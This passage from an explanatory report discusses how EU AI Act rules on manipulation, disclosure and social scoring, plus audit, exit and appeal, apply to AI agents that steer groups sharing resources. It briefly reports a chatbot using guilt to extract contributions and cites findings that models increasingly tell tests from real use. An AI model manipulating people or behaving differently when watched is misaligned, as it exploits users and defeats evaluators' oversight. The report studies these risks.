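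The requirement of significant harm leaves a lot of manipulation lawful. The flood game's tailored chatbot used guilt to get people to give a fraction of a token more, and no court would call that significant harm. A chatbot that lied to residents about a real flood could well fall under the ban, because its victims might lose their homes. So the Act doesn't prohibit manipulation for a good cause when it does each person little harm, and a well-meaning operator would be most tempted to use that kind.

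The disclosure rule has applied since August 2, 2026. Developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. This rules out most bots that pass as human, and so also a general policy of secrecy that a community might otherwise accept. But the rule covers only the agent's identity, so an operator can comply without disclosing the agent's aim or method. It is also unclear whether a bot that silently adds tokens to a pot is "interacting directly" with anyone.

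A third rule in the Act matters for planners because it bans scoring people on their social behavior over time if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A planner that gives less water to a farmer who overused the same canal stays within one setting, but a bank that used the farmer's reputation would be applying it in an unrelated one. Permanent exclusion after a single missed payment, which the proportional rule imposed in the common-pool game, might be disproportionate even within one setting.

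Under European data protection law, a person seriously affected by a fully automated decision can usually ask for a human to review it and can contest the result. The experiments did not include this right.

| Method | What the law mainly demands | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser or persuasive chatbot | Say that it is AI; no seriously harmful deception | Its aim, and the choice of which facts to mention |
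| Artificial player | Say that it is AI, if it deals with people directly | Showing its contributions separately from people's |
| Planner that changes links | No disproportionate or unrelated penalties | The consent of people who lose their links |
| Planner that divides money | The same, and human review of serious decisions | A vote on the rule |
| Delegate | Tell the people it deals with that it is AI | A trial run before anyone commits |

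Every method could meet these rules in some form. Advisers and delegates would need the fewest changes, while a planner that divides money would need people to staff its reviews.

### Audit, exit and appeal

An audit has to measure how an agent affects people's choices, because the agent's instructions may not reveal this, as Parisi and colleagues found when their facilitators shifted money between charities. An outside auditor would also need to know who gained and what the agent said to people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test before release is weaker evidence than it once was.

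Simple rules avoid most of this work. Before the season starts, anyone with a calculator can check what the formula for dividing the common pool would pay a farmer who returned nothing. With a trained neural network, an auditor can only test many cases and hope they include the important ones. The formula performed about as well as the network in Koster and colleagues' experiments, so a community would give up little by choosing it.

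An agent that serves one person is easy to leave. Drivers on the charging tariff could overrule the system on any night, and a household could cancel its energy reports, though the New York study suggests that utilities should ask before sending them. Leaving is much harder when the agent controls something people need, such as the only canal in a valley. People there need to be able to appeal decisions and vote the planner out, because they can't rely on leaving.

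A decision on an appeal must come quickly enough to matter. A farmer who missed a payment while in the hospital would need a decision before the next watering, and access to water until then. The person who hears the appeal must be able to restore an allocation, and shouldn't work for whoever profits from the penalty. The whole group should decide objections to the rule itself. It could also give the planner a fixed term, so that the planner stops unless the members vote to renew it.
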